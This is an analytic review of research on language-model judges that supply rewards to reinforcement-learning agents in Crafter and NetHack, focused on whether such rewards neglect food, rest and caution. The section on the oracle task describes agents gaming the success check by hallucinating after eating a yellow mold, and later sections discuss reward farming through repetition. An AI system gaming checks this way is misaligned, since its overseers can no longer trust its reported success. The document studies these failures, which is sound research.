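According to the model's notes, eating a plant requires facing a ripe one, but its reward function checks only that the agent faces a plant. If the researchers ran the function as printed, the agent could earn the reward as soon as it had planted a sapling, without waiting for it to ripen. A similar error affects a milestone, the wooden pickaxe. Its function looks for a table among nearby creatures, although the prompt classifies tables as terrain, so as printed the agent could not earn that reward. Neither error is good evidence that the model is biased toward dramatic events, since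 one makes the reward for eating too easy to earn and the other blocks the reward for a tool.

Chen and colleagues also report that an agent rewarded only for changes in health avoided exploration and concentrated on survival. If so, rewarding only upkeep would discourage exploration. The evidence is thin, though. The results table lists 0 training steps for that agent, so its score of 0.9 may be that of an agent that had learned nothing. Random play scored 1.6 in Liu, Huan and colleagues' comparison, although with a different set of actions. Adding the model-written achievement rewards gave a score of 9.7 after four million steps, which rose to 12.3 with a penalty for attempting actions whose requirements were not met. Chen and colleagues do not report success rates for separate achievements.

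### A planner with instructions to consider survival

*Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is unusual in that its prompt directly covers upkeep. In its system, SGRL, the model DeepSeek-R1 writes a program that chooses goals for the agent, and the prompt requires the program to assess survival needs. The captions give levels such as food, water and health as percentages, and one example shows an agent with no food or water left and 11 per cent health. The agent receives the goals as extra input, and they restrict which actions it can take, but reaching a goal earns no reward in itself.

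Qi and colleagues tested SGRL in Craftax-Classic, a much faster version of Crafter, and reran ELLM there with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, as the judge. The table shows the results after five million steps.

| Method | Score | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 50.5 | 14.3 |
| SGRL | 33.8 | 13.0 |
| ELLM with DeepSeek-V3 | 28.4 | 12.2 |
| PPO, a standard learning algorithm without a language model | 24.8 | 11.9 |

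ELLM leads PPO by 3.6 points, while PPO's results varied by 5.7 points (one standard deviation) across training runs. SGRL's lead is clearer, but the survival instructions may not have contributed to it. Qi and colleagues removed the goal priorities and the restrictions on actions in separate experiments. They did not remove the survival assessment, which would have tested whether the survival instructions helped.

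Qi and colleagues plot a success curve for each achievement. SGRL's curves for waking up and planting a sapling level off once they are high. The paper takes this as a sign of foresight, because these achievements "do not facilitate later exploration", but it may only mean that there was little room left to improve. Planting a sapling is also required for a later achievement, eating its fruit. Sleep unlocks no tool, but an agent that never sleeps eventually loses health. Qi and colleagues' remark is a small example of people ranking upkeep low because it doesn't lead to the next milestone, as a judge might.

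Other recent work also concentrates on the deeper achievements in the game. *Causal-aware Large Language Models* (2025) breaks its results down by achievement, and its commentary stresses "deeper accomplishments". *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested that system and AdaRefiner with the small model Qwen3-8B, and they scored 27.7 and 26.8 respectively after five million steps. A second meal or drink does not raise such scores.

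SGRL's restrictions on actions may also prevent agents from doing nothing. For each goal, DeepSeek-V3 selects the relevant actions from the game's 17, and the program blocks the others. The blocking is strictest 40 per cent of the way through training and ends after 80 per cent. "Do nothing" is one of the 17 actions, but none of the prompt's four examples selects it, and the example for sleeping allows only "sleep". If the model follows these examples, an agent guarding a sapling in the middle of training can't stand still while the fruit ripens.

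## What did NetHack agents learn from messages ranked by a language model?

ELLM's judge could undervalue upkeep only by leaving it out of its suggestions. Motif's judge instead compares messages that NetHack has already displayed, including messages about food and hunger, so a preference for dramatic events should show up in the scores. Klissarov and colleagues published the highest- and lowest-scoring messages. Messages about hunger score low, yet agents trained on these scores lived longer than agents trained on the game's own score.

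### Half a million comparisons

To collect messages, Klissarov and colleagues trained agents to maximise NetHack's score for a billion steps, in ten separate runs, and recorded 100 games after every 100 million steps. They drew 500,000 pairs of messages from these games. For each pair, the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 wrote background on NetHack, analysed the two messages, and chose the better one or neither. The researchers discarded about a tenth of the pairs because the model gave no usable answer.

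Agents that chase the score mostly fight and descend. The language model therefore compared messages from this style of play, and probably few from careful players who rest before a fight and save food for later.

The standing instructions ask Llama 2 to judge "good gameplaying and progress". The default prompt then tells it to prefer agents that maximise the score, and gives as examples "killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs in the dungeon". It doesn't mention food, health or survival. The researchers also tried a prompt without the sentence about maximising the score. Agents trained on the resulting reward scored well, but not as well as those trained with the default prompt. The published lists of highest- and lowest-ranked messages come from the default prompt, so if a message about a kill ranks above one about a meal, that may reflect the instruction as much as anything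 Llama 2 learned from text.

The network that scores the messages learns by minimising a loss, averaged over all the pairs. For messages a and b, the loss is:

- −log P(a) if the judge chose a
- −log P(b) if the judge chose b
- −½ log P(a) − ½ log P(b) if the judge chose neither

P(a) is the network's probability that the judge prefers a, calculated with the formula in the first section, and P(b) = 1 − P(a). When the judge chooses a, training raises a's score relative to b's. When the judge chooses neither, training pulls the two scores together, because the last expression is smallest when P(a) is one half.

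If the judge picks kills over meals in nine comparisons out of ten, the best-fitting scores differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. This gap depends on how consistently the judge picks kills, not on how strong its preference is. A slight preference that holds in every comparison produces a larger gap than a strong preference that sometimes reverses. Ranking can therefore turn a mild preference for events over upkeep into a large difference in reward.

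Before training the agent, the researchers standardise the scores, set the lower half to zero, and shrink the reward each time a message recurs in an episode.

The agent could learn to eat when hungry because, unlike the judge, it receives the map and a status line with its hit points and hunger. But the standard interface didn't let agents eat most of the food they carried, so the researchers added an action that makes the agent eat a random item from its pack. Without this action, even a reward that favoured meals would have had little effect on how much agents ate.

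### Where hunger and meals rank

The researchers print about twenty of the highest-scoring messages and about as many of the lowest. The table gives a selection.

| Message | Where it ranks | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| "The door opens." | Highest | A way into somewhere new |
| "You descend the stairs." | Highest | A new dungeon level |
| "You kill the newt!" | Highest | The death of one of the weakest monsters |
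| "You find a hidden passage." | Highest | A successful search |
| "There is a sewer rat corpse here; eat it?" | Highest | A possible meal |
| "This orange is delicious! You feel weak now." | Lowest | A meal, and the character's hunger after it |
| "You hit it. You are beginning to feel hungry." | Lowest | A blow against an unseen monster, and the start of hunger |
| "You swap places with your kitten." | Lowest | A harmless move |

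Killing a newt and killing a grid bug both appear near the top of the ranking. The prompt named killing monsters as a goal, and the judge apparently gave credit for it even when the monster posed no danger.

The corpse messages seem to contradict the hypothesis, since their high scores put eating among the best things an agent can do. NetHack displays a prompt to eat a corpse when the player uses the eat command while standing on one. The agent earns the reward when the prompt appears, whether it answers yes or no. The prompt also doesn't show whether the agent is hungry or how old the corpse is, and old corpses can be deadly. So the high score encourages an agent to try eating whether or not it is a good time to eat.

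Klissarov and colleagues also found that the judge generally preferred longer messages, and they warn that this may make the reward worse. The corpse questions are among the longest messages on the list, so their length may have raised their rank. Length can't explain the whole ranking, because the top message, "The door opens.", has only three words. But if short messages do tend to score lower, routine acts that the game reports in a few words would be marked down for a reason unrelated to their usefulness.

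"You feel healthy!" also appears among the highest-scoring messages, but it probably doesn't refer to healing. NetHack displays it when a monk gains poison resistance at level 3, and here it follows "You kill the gecko!" and "Welcome to experience level 3." The judge was most likely rewarding the kill and the new level.

The orange message is the clearest case of the judge scoring upkeep low, but the judge may have misread it. NetHack normally describes worsening hunger as "beginning to feel" hungry or weak, as in the message about the unseen monster. After a meal, "You feel weak now" probably means that the character had been fainting from hunger and has recovered to being weak. If so, the orange may have saved its life. The judge had only the text, in which a character eats something and feels weak. The lack of information about how hungry the character was before could explain the mistake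 without any bias against routine events.

Both messages have low scores, which the researchers set to zero, so the agent gets no direct penalty for becoming hungry and no direct reward for the orange.

Successful searching ranks higher. Players usually find hidden doors and passages by spending several turns examining a wall, and both discoveries rank near the top. A player who searches and finds nothing learns that the passage is probably elsewhere, but the game displays no message for that. Resting appears on neither list, presumably because it produces no message either.

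When the researchers asked Llama 2 about NetHack, its answer included the advice that players must "carefully manage their resources, such as food, water, and health" (NetHack characters don't get thirsty). In the two sample comparisons the researchers print, however, its summary of the goal mentions descending, treasure, monsters and avoiding death, but not food. As in ALFWorld, the model may not have applied what it had learned about upkeep, although two samples are too few to establish a pattern.

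The samples also show how little information the judge had. In one, Llama 2 preferred a message about a staircase and a helmet to "It's solid stone." It wrote that the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon, but the message described a staircase going up. In the other, it compared a blank message with "It's solid stone.", chose neither, and wrote that a description of the player's surroundings, inventory and current floor would be more helpful.

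### Agents that lived longer

Klissarov and colleagues compared agents trained on the game's score, on the judge's reward, and on both. The score-only agent rushed down the dungeon, because each new level brings points and more gold, and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The judge-only agent lived longer, got more kills and experience, and even scored higher than the agent trained to maximise the score. The agent trained on both rewards scored highest of all. It used its better fighting skills to go deeper, and died sooner than the judge-only agent.

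The researchers describe the judge-only agent's behaviour as "tailored for survival", which is the best evidence in the NetHack work against the idea that a judge's reward leads agents to neglect upkeep. A count of meals or of turns spent resting would make it stronger, but the researchers describe only the agents' combat, experience, gold, score, depth and length of life. Depth could explain some of the difference in survival, because deeper levels contain stronger monsters and an agent that stays near the surface can live longer without taking better care of itself. The judge-only agent also had less reason to hurry downwards, since its reward for "You descend the stairs." shrank with each repetition while the score kept rising with new levels. Comparing how long each agent survived on the same dungeon level would help to separate caution about descending from self-care.

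The agents also differed in how often they killed their pets. Every NetHack character starts with a pet, usually a kitten or a little dog, which fights alongside it. Killing the pet helps an agent's score in two ways: the agent earns points for the kill, and it no longer loses points when the pet kills monsters first. The score agent killed its pet in 99.4 per cent of games and the judge-only agent in 33.4 per cent, though the latter result was far less consistent, with a spread of about 25 percentage points.

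Sparing a pet is a form of inaction, because the agent gives up an easy kill to keep a companion that will be useful later. Messages about kicking a kitten or a dog are among the judge's least preferred, so the agent had nothing to gain from attacking. A judge's reward can therefore remove an incentive for harmful action that the game's own score creates, though this doesn't by itself teach the agent what a living pet is worth. The restraint also depends on the prompt. When the researchers told the judge to prefer agents that engage in combat, the game's request to confirm an attack on the little dog was among the messages that rose most in the ranking.

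The combat prompt was one of three that the researchers used to steer behaviour. Compared with a prompt that gave no goal, asking for combat raised kills by 150 per cent, asking for gold raised the gold collected by 106 per cent, and asking for descent raised levels descended by 17 per cent. The researchers did not try a prompt asking for care over food and health.

### What if every message earned the same?

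A reward for messages might work simply because messages mark events, regardless of how the language model ranks them. To test this, Klissarov and colleagues trained a control agent that earned 1 for every message, with no language model to rank them. If it had matched Motif, the ranking would have added nothing.

None of the alternative rewards that the researchers tested matched Motif. They didn't improve significantly on training with the game's score alone, or make meaningful progress on the much harder task of finding a character called the oracle. The judge's ranking therefore contributed to Motif's higher scores.

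The same control could help test whether the ranking skews agents away from upkeep. It rewards a kill, a meal and a hunger warning equally, so its agents would show how much upkeep agents do when every message counts the same. If Motif agents ate less than these agents at a similar depth and experience level, the ranking would be the likely reason. The researchers compared the two groups on scores and task success, which don't answer this question. The control also can't show the effect of giving no reward when no message appears, because both rewards depend on messages and resting usually produces none.

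### Thousands of turns on the first level

In the oracle task, the game gives a reward of 50 when the agent reaches the oracle, who lives at least five levels down. Agents with both rewards succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, while no earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. Klissarov and colleagues looked at how the agents did it and found that they almost never left the first level.

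The agents had found a way to trigger the reward without making the journey to the oracle. First they survived for thousands of turns until they came across a yellow mold, a fungus that doesn't appear early in most games. They killed it and ate it at once, which made them hallucinate. A hallucinating character sees monsters as other creatures, so the agent approached a monster and did not attack it, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent survived and the hallucination lasted long enough, the monster eventually looked like the oracle, and the success checker recorded a win.

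The researchers treat this as a safety problem, which they call misalignment by composition because the judge's reward and the task reward each led to acceptable behaviour separately but produced cheating when combined. The result is encouraging for upkeep, however, because the agent stayed alive for a long time, ate something for its effect, and avoided fighting when a fight would have ruined the plan. A NetHack character starts with 900 points of nutrition and normally uses about one per turn, so an agent that lasts thousands of turns must also have eaten ordinary food or prayed successfully for relief from hunger.

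The agent may have learned to wait because of the large reward at the end. The researchers multiplied the oracle task's reward by 10 and the judge's reward by 0.1, so a win was worth 500, while even a highly ranked message probably earned well under 1. The agent could therefore learn to wait even if the judge's reward didn't favor waiting. But an agent trained on the task reward alone never found the trick, so the judge's reward must have helped, most likely by teaching the agent to fight and survive long enough to meet the mold.

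The trick also depended on the wording of the judge's prompt. When the prompt asked for much the same judgment in different words, the agents learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle. It's therefore risky to judge from one prompt whether a language model is patient. The researchers also changed the task so that a hallucinating agent couldn't win, and Motif still succeeded, though less often.

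### Judging one message at a time

ONI rewards a meal as much as a kill only if the judge labels the meal "helpful". In their prompt, Zheng and colleagues reserved this label for "extremely helpful" messages and told the judge to put unhelpful, neutral and lukewarm ones together in the other category. A routine meal could easily count as lukewarm.

The prompt includes four worked examples. Three are labeled extremely helpful: killing a goblin and reaching a new experience level, hearing someone count money, and collecting five gold pieces. The fourth, a closed door, is labeled neutral. None concerns food, rest or health.

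The prompt also tells the judge that "helpful" means helpful for solving the game, not informative for the player's decisions. But checking is useful because it informs decisions, so a judge that follows this instruction would have reason to label it unhelpful. The example about counting money seems to break the rule, since the sound only suggests that gold may be nearby. Perhaps the judge would also credit information when it points to treasure.

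Zheng and colleagues trained agents on the reward from each of ONI's three versions, without any reward from the game, then measured experience level, dungeon level, gold and the number of locations explored. The classifier version beat Motif on three of the four. An agent could do well on these measures of progress by playing either carefully or carelessly, and none of them covers eating, resting or how long the agent survives.

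A simpler system did nearly as well as Motif and ONI on the main tasks, which makes the measures even less informative. The researchers built a variant of ELLM that has no judge and rewards a message more the closer its word vectors are to those of an instruction to kill monsters, collect gold and descend. When they gave it two opposite goals, to collect gold without killing monsters and to kill monsters without collecting gold, it produced nearly identical agents, while ONI's table version produced agents that behaved differently. Early success in NetHack evidently doesn't require much understanding of language, so it can't show that a judge understands when upkeep matters.

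In one experiment with the ranking version, Zheng and colleagues removed duplicates so that each distinct message had the same chance of appearing in a comparison, and the agents failed to learn. There were about 70,000 distinct messages, so the blank message, one of the most common in play, rarely appeared in comparisons. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the reward model needs reliable scores for the messages that agents meet most often. An agent usually sees the blank message while it rests, waits or walks, so that message's score largely determines how quiet time is valued relative to everything else. If the score is unreliable, the agent may learn to seek out or avoid quiet time for no good reason.

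These experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters as the judge. A version nearly nine times as large gave Motif no significant advantage on the score and oracle tasks, whereas its larger Llama 2 judges had clearly outperformed the smaller ones. Zheng and colleagues' result suggests that, at least by their measures, a larger model does not necessarily produce a better reward once the judge can interpret the early game's messages.

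### Ratings, code and longer stretches of play

Preferences may exaggerate small differences, and an obvious alternative is to ask the language model for a number. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) trained NetHack agents without any reward from the game, using preferences between pairs, direct ratings from 0 to 5, reward code written by the language model, or the similarity between an observation and a description of the goal. Preferences gave the highest game score, and their advantage over direct ratings was much larger than in a set of short web-browsing tasks.

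The prompts for both methods named kills, gold and descent, which the game score also rewards. The experiment therefore shows which method produces a higher score, but not which is better at keeping an agent fed. A rating could express that a meal is nearly as useful as a kill, but the poor result for ratings is only weak evidence against rewarding upkeep.

Klissarov and colleagues also replaced Motif's rule that shrinks the reward for repeated messages. They showed the judge two sequences of observations instead of two single ones, and told it to avoid sequences with a lot of repetition. The new prompt performed about as well as the old rule. But performance collapsed if the judge's preferences were collected only once at the start, instead of from new examples as the agent improved. It also collapsed if the reward depended on a single observation.

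Longer sequences could help a judge to recognise upkeep. A sequence might show an agent with few hit points resting and then winning a fight, which no single message would reveal. But resting for twenty turns means repeating one action twenty times, and searching a wall looks much the same. A judge that follows the instruction to avoid repetition would mark both down unless it recognised why the agent was repeating itself.

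Judging a precaution's value also requires some ability to predict what would happen without it, and the researchers report weak results on two simpler tests of prediction. In one, the models had to choose which of two observations, one real and one random, would follow a given action. In the other, they had to choose which of two actions had led to a given observation. When the researchers asked a model to write out the next NetHack observation, its accuracy was zero. Reproducing a whole observation is a harsh test, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Still, a model that can't predict the effect of one action would have trouble estimating how a missed meal will matter hundreds of turns later.

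### Asking for checks and meals

*MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) partly remedies the lack of context in the orange message. Along with the message, it gave the judge some of the character's statistics and how they had changed over the previous 100 steps. The paper uses hunger to explain why the change matters. A character that is now hungry may have been full earlier and neglected to eat, or it may have been fainting and just eaten. A judge told only that the character is hungry can't tell which.

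Removing the statistics cut overall performance to almost 30 per cent of its full level. Keeping them but leaving out how they had changed lowered performance about as much. These results cover all the tasks together, so they don't show how much of the loss came from misjudged hunger.

MaestroMotif trains five separate skills, each with its own reward from a judge, and has a language model write a program that switches between them. The Discoverer explores a level, the Descender and Ascender look for stairs, the Merchant deals with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars. Altars reveal whether an item is cursed, and using a cursed item can be fatal, so the Worshipper's main job is to check items. Its prompt instructs the judge to strongly encourage players who do this.

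The table compares MaestroMotif, whose skills had no training on the particular tasks, with a Motif agent trained separately for each one.

| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked at altars, average number | 1.60 | 0.05 |
| Items identified by a shopkeeper's price, average number | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Reach experience level 4 on the first dungeon level, sell an item, then survive 300 more steps | 7.09% | 0% |
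| Find the Gnomish Mines, eat there after getting hungry, then reach the oracle's level | 7.91% | 0% |

Klissarov and colleagues then gave the Motif agent's judge all the prior knowledge that had gone into MaestroMotif's prompts, but the agent still checked only 0.04 items on average. Telling the judge that checking is valuable was not enough, and the agent also needed a separate skill for checking and a program that used it when an altar was in reach. Some neglect of checking evidently comes from the agent's difficulty in learning to do it, and would remain even if the judge valued checking correctly.

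No skill is devoted to eating, so the program can't directly tell the agent to eat. Instead, it keeps the Discoverer active in the Gnomish Mines until the agent has eaten, then sends the agent toward the oracle. The Discoverer's prompt praises adventurous players who fight monsters or find gold and scrolls, and doesn't mention food or survival. In the successful game illustrated, the agent became hungry after a few hundred turns and ate, which it had learned to do from rewards for adventure.

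The success rate of 7.91 per cent is low, but it doesn't measure how often the agent ate. The agent also had to find the Mines, which it did in 46 per cent of games when that was the whole task, and reach the oracle's level, which it did in 29 per cent. The researchers don't report how many attempts failed because the agent never ate. In the other task, the agent had to meet other requirements before surviving 300 steps, so the 7.09 per cent success rate is a poor measure of survival alone.

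Some of the prompts directly discourage caution. The Descender's prompt describes going down as urgent and instructs the judge to strongly avoid staying on the same level. The Ascender's prompt instructs the judge to dislike staying on the same level "no matter the consequences". Stopping to recover hit points before taking the stairs means staying on the same level, so a judge that followed either prompt would penalize it even if the judge could predict that the agent would otherwise die.

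## How do the rules around the judge treat repeated upkeep?

Ordinary program code turns the judge's answers into the agent's numerical reward. In ELLM, Motif and ONI, that code reduces or cancels the reward for doing the same thing again, so a second drink or a tenth meal would earn less even if the judge rated each one perfectly.

### One reward per goal

ELLM rewards each goal at most once per episode, so neither a second crafting table nor a second drink earns a reward. This matters more for upkeep, because an agent needs only one iron pickaxe but has to keep drinking.

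In the simplified Crafter used earlier, water falls by one point every 25 steps and each drink restores one point. Over 3,000 steps the agent loses 120 points of water. It starts with 9, so it needs at least 111 drinks to avoid running out. Under ELLM's rule, it can earn a reward for only one of those drinks, but it can earn the full reward for each of the game's six tools because it needs to make each tool only once.

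Du and colleagues chose chopping four trees in a row as a follow-up task, noting that the rule should have kept agents from doing this regularly in earlier training. The rule would also discourage taking four drinks in a row, which an agent needs before a long trip. The "oracle" agent in their Crafter comparison followed the same rule, so its lead over ELLM doesn't show how much the rule hurts performance.

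One version of ELLM also gives the agent the list of suggested goals as an input. The code filters the list first, so "drink water" disappears after the first drink, no matter how thirsty the agent becomes.

The version without the list may accidentally weaken the rule's effect. That agent receives only the last four images and a caption of its current situation, which don't show whether it drank a thousand steps ago, so it can't reliably tell a drink that will earn 1 from one that will earn 0. It would probably learn a value somewhere in between, which would make it more inclined to take later drinks than if it knew they would earn 0. Du and colleagues did not test this.

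### Dividing by the cube of the count

Motif's code counts how often each message has appeared in the current game and divides the reward by the cube of that count. If a message earns a reward of s the first time, then

reward for the nth appearance = s / n³

With s = 1, the second appearance earns 0.125, the third 0.037 and the tenth 0.001. Even endless repetition has a limit:

1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + … ≈ 1.202

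All the repeats together are worth about a fifth of the first appearance. This is only slightly more generous than ELLM's rule.

The count depends on the exact wording. "You kill the newt!" and "You kill the grid bug!" are different messages, so killing the first grid bug earns the full reward no matter how many newts the agent has already killed. The table assumes that every message earns 1 on its first appearance.

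| Ten events in one game | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Killing ten different kinds of monster | 10 |
| Killing ten newts | 1.20 |
| Finding gold ten times, in ten different amounts | 10 |
| Going down ten staircases | 1.20 |
| Opening the question "eat it?" over ten different kinds of corpse | 10 |
| Eating ten oranges, with the same message each time | 1.20 |

The rule therefore favours events that the game describes in varied words, which are not always milestones. Going down the stairs is one of the most obvious milestones in NetHack, but it always produces the same message and so loses its reward quickly. Messages about eating corpses name the monster, so an agent that eats whatever it has just killed keeps getting new messages, unlike one that lives on a store of one food.

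Kills still have an advantage over resting, which has no message that could vary. NetHack often joins several events into one message. "You kill the gecko! Welcome to experience level 3. You feel healthy!" is a different text from "You kill the gecko!", so a second gecko can earn the full reward again if its death brings a new level.

Zheng and colleagues also divided each message's reward by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in that game. They did this in all their ONI experiments, including those with yes-or-no labels. A meal labelled "helpful" therefore earns as much as a kill with the same label when both messages are new in that game, but it earns less each time its message repeats.

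The rule may not need to be this steep. When Klissarov and colleagues varied the exponent, the game score held up across a wide range of values and collapsed only when they stopped counting. With an exponent of 1 instead of 3, the tenth appearance of a message would earn 0.1 instead of 0.001, and ten appearances would earn 2.93 in total instead of 1.20. A smaller exponent might have left more reward for repeated meals without lowering the score much. The researchers did not measure how the exponent affected eating or resting.

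### Rewards below the median

Motif's code also sets every reward below the median to zero, which removes the judge's preference against hunger warnings from the reward. Klissarov and colleagues write that they give up some of the reward's meaning "in order to reduce noise".

A judge that sees only messages can reward prevention only by marking down the messages that result from neglect, and the threshold prevents it from doing so.

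Removing the threshold would only partly restore the penalty, because dividing by the cube of the count would also shrink it each time the agent let itself go hungry again. If the penalty for the first hunger warning were 1.8, the penalty for the second identical warning would be 0.225, and for the tenth it would be 0.0018.

However, the threshold spared the agent a penalty for eating the orange, whose message the judge probably misread. A judge that often misinterprets upkeep does less damage when the code ignores its negative judgments.

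There is still less reason to keep the threshold than to keep counting. Klissarov and colleagues report that counting in some form is critical and that Motif is otherwise very robust to these settings, which suggests designers could let more of the judge's negative judgments through without lowering the score. But that robustness was found on the score task, where an agent can do well for a while without paying much attention to food.

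### Steps without a message

Most NetHack screens carry no message, so the reward for a blank message matters a great deal to an agent that rests or waits. Klissarov and colleagues do not report this reward. Their formula makes no exception for blank messages, so the network presumably scores them like any other text. The judge's indifference between a blank message and "It's solid stone." doesn't help determine that score, because neither text appears in the printed lists of highest- and lowest-ranked messages.

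If the blank message scores below the median, every quiet step earns zero. If it scores above, the first quiet step earns something, the tenth earns a thousandth of that, and all the quiet steps in a game of several thousand turns together earn at most 1.2 times as much as the first. In both cases, twenty turns of rest before a dangerous fight earn almost nothing, as do twenty turns of pointless standing about. This would be true even if the judge rated patience very highly.

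Blank messages also seem to have been less common in the pairs the judge compared than on the screens agents meet. If 80 per cent of screens have a blank message, two screens drawn at random will both have blank messages 64 per cent of the time. Klissarov and colleagues found identical messages in only about 5 to 10 per cent of their pairs. If they drew the two screens in each pair independently, at most about a third of the sampled screens had blank messages, since 0.32 × 0.32 is about 0.10. They don't explain the difference.

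In the ranking version of ONI, the blank message also affects how much reward other messages earn. Motif's code calculates its average and cut-off once, from the stored data. ONI's data keep changing, so Zheng and colleagues subtract a running average of the scores the agent has encountered and set anything below that average to zero. Most screens have no message, so the blank message's score makes up most of the average. A message then earns reward only if it ranks clearly above the blank message, and a meal that the judge considers slightly better than nothing happening earns almost nothing.

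This may help explain why agents failed to learn after Zheng and colleagues removed duplicates. Removing them made the blank message's score unreliable, and an error in that score would have shifted the zero point for every other message.

### Why the rules are there

These rules solve a problem that Du and colleagues found when they let ELLM agents earn the reward for the same goal repeatedly. The agents learned to repeat a small set of easy goals and explored little else.

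Without the count, Motif's agents got stuck in endless loops, pursuing things they could not do. The judge's rewards encouraged them to seek out armour and weapons, which makes sense for a human player, but the version of the game used for the score task has no actions for using such objects. The agents stayed trapped because the reward kept coming whether or not they made progress.

Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness in their word-vector variant of ELLM, which has no judge. Without the division by the cube of the count, its success rate was zero on all three tasks they tested.

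Some arithmetic shows why repetition is so attractive. Suppose that a Crafter agent earns 1 for every drink and stands at a lake drinking at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its return is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

An agent that unlocked all 22 achievements at once, at 1 each, would earn 22. Drinking repeatedly would be the better strategy unless each drink earned less than 0.22, and the real limit would be much lower because the achievements take thousands of steps. ELLM agents wouldn't have to be thirsty, since ELLM rewards attempts, whether or not they succeed.

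Repeated rewards for upkeep may not even produce upkeep. Motif rewards the appearance of NetHack's prompt about eating a corpse, whatever the agent answers. Without the count, an agent could bring up the prompt, decline, and repeat, collecting a reward each time without eating anything.

### Tying the reward to need

If every repetition earns a reward, the agent can farm rewards by repeating an easy act just to collect them. If only the first time earns a reward, the agent has no direct encouragement to meet needs that recur. Both rules depend on how often the agent has done something, not on whether it needed to do it again.

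One alternative is to reward a drink only when the agent is thirsty. In the simplified Crafter, the agent loses a point of water every 25 steps, so if it earns 1 for each drink taken below the maximum of 9 points, it can collect that reward once every 25 steps. Its return from staying at the lake is 1 / (1 − 0.99²⁵), or about 4.5, compared with 100 for unlimited drinking. Each necessary drink earns the same reward for as long as the agent lives.

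ELLM would need little new code to reward repeated upkeep. Its captions already mention unmet needs, so the filter could put "drink water" back on the list of goals whenever water ran low. Du and colleagues did not try this, and neither Motif nor ONI has such a rule.

The choice of cut-off creates a new problem, though. Suppose a drink earns a reward only when water is at 2 points or lower. An agent that drinks once at 2, waits until water drops back to 2 and drinks again earns a reward every 25 steps. A more careful agent that fills up to 9 earns only one reward, because the drinks above 2 earn nothing, and then has to wait 175 steps for another. The careless agent earns seven times as much by staying close to dying of thirst.

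This incentive disappears if the agent loses as much reward when water falls as it gains when water rises, because letting water drop and then restoring it nets roughly zero. Crafter's own reward treats health this way. Potential-based shaping is an exact version of the idea that also accounts for discounting.

An agent's need for upkeep also depends on what it is about to do. The agent in the earlier example, with 5 points of water and a 180-step trip ahead, needs to drink before it leaves, but a rule with a cut-off at 4 doesn't reward that drink. A judge given the plan could reward it, which is a reason to keep the judge involved instead of relying on a fixed cut-off.

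Richer captions alone would not be enough. ONI's ranking version trains a network on labels that the judge bases only on the game's messages, so the labels would not teach it to score the same meal higher for a starving character. The network could in principle make that distinction, because it also receives the state of the game.

More detailed captions can also defeat the counting rule. If the captions gave a sapling's age as 300 steps, then 301, then 302, each would count as a new caption, and an agent could earn the full reward at every step by watching the plant. That might encourage patience, but it would also bring back reward farming. To prevent this, the code would have to ignore the numbers when counting captions and show them only to the judge.

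Tying reward to need works best where the game measures the need, as it does for food, water, rest and health. A growing sapling is similar, since the game tracks its ripeness even though the captions leave it out. Neither game measures the need for checking, which depends on what the agent doesn't know. Inaction is even harder to reward this way, because an agent that declines a dangerous fight isn't responding to a shortage that a program could read off a status line. Rewarding every avoided fight would bring back the original problem, since an agent can avoid fights indefinitely by standing in a corner.

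## Does an agent have to be paid for upkeep in order to learn it?

An agent does not always need direct reward for upkeep in order to learn it. Under counting rules and thresholds, a NetHack or Crafter agent gets almost no direct reward for its tenth meal or its twentieth turn of rest. But the agent is trained to maximize its return, so it can still learn to drink because drinking lets it reach more milestones. Whether it learns this depends on the discount factor, how often it happens to drink before it has learned to, and what it gives up by drinking.

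### Ten steps at the lake

Suppose that an agent earns 1 for a milestone every ten steps, that drinking earns nothing, and that the agent is already thirsty. If it pushes on, it collects five milestones and dies at step 50. If it first spends ten steps drinking, it misses the milestone at step 10 but collects nineteen others, from step 20 to step 200. The two returns are:

- Pushing on: γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + … + γ⁵⁰
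- Drinking first: γ²⁰ + γ³⁰ + … + γ²⁰⁰

| Discount factor | Return from pushing on | Return from drinking first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 3.74 | 7.29 |
| 0.999 | 4.85 | 17.05 |

Both agents collect the milestones at steps 20 to 50, so the choice is between one milestone at step 10 and fifteen after step 50. At a discount factor of 0.99, the early milestone is worth 0.90 and the later ones total 4.46. At 0.9, the early one is worth 0.35 and the later ones total less than 0.003. The two returns are equal at a discount factor of about 0.972.

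Above that point, the agent's best policy is to drink, even though no judge rewards drinking. Below it, the best policy is to push on and die, and more training would only bring the agent closer to that policy.

### How credit gets back to the drink

PPO, the learning algorithm behind Motif and many similar systems, trains a second network alongside the policy. This network, the critic, estimates V(s), the return that the agent can expect from state s. After each step, the algorithm compares the estimate with what happened:

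δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for the step and s′ is the next state. If δ is positive, the step turned out better than the critic's estimate, so training makes the action more likely and raises the estimate for s.

At first, the critic gives thirsty and well-watered states much the same value. When the agent happens to drink, it keeps reaching milestones after step 50, and the critic raises its estimates for the states just before those milestones. In later episodes, those higher estimates raise the estimates for the states before them, and this continues back to the states at the lake.

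Suppose the agent usually pushes on, so the critic values the thirsty state at 3.74. Ten steps later, the agent has plenty of water and the state's value is 8.06, or 7.29 when discounted back ten steps. The ten drinking steps therefore receive a total credit of 7.29 − 3.74 = 3.55, although r is zero at every one.

Agents do learn unrewarded acts in practice. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained PPO agents on DoorKey, a grid puzzle where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The game rewards only reaching the goal. On a 5 by 5 grid, agents trained with that reward alone ended up succeeding in 99.8 per cent of episodes. Picking up the key, like the drink, brings no reward itself and leads to one only later, though it isn't upkeep.

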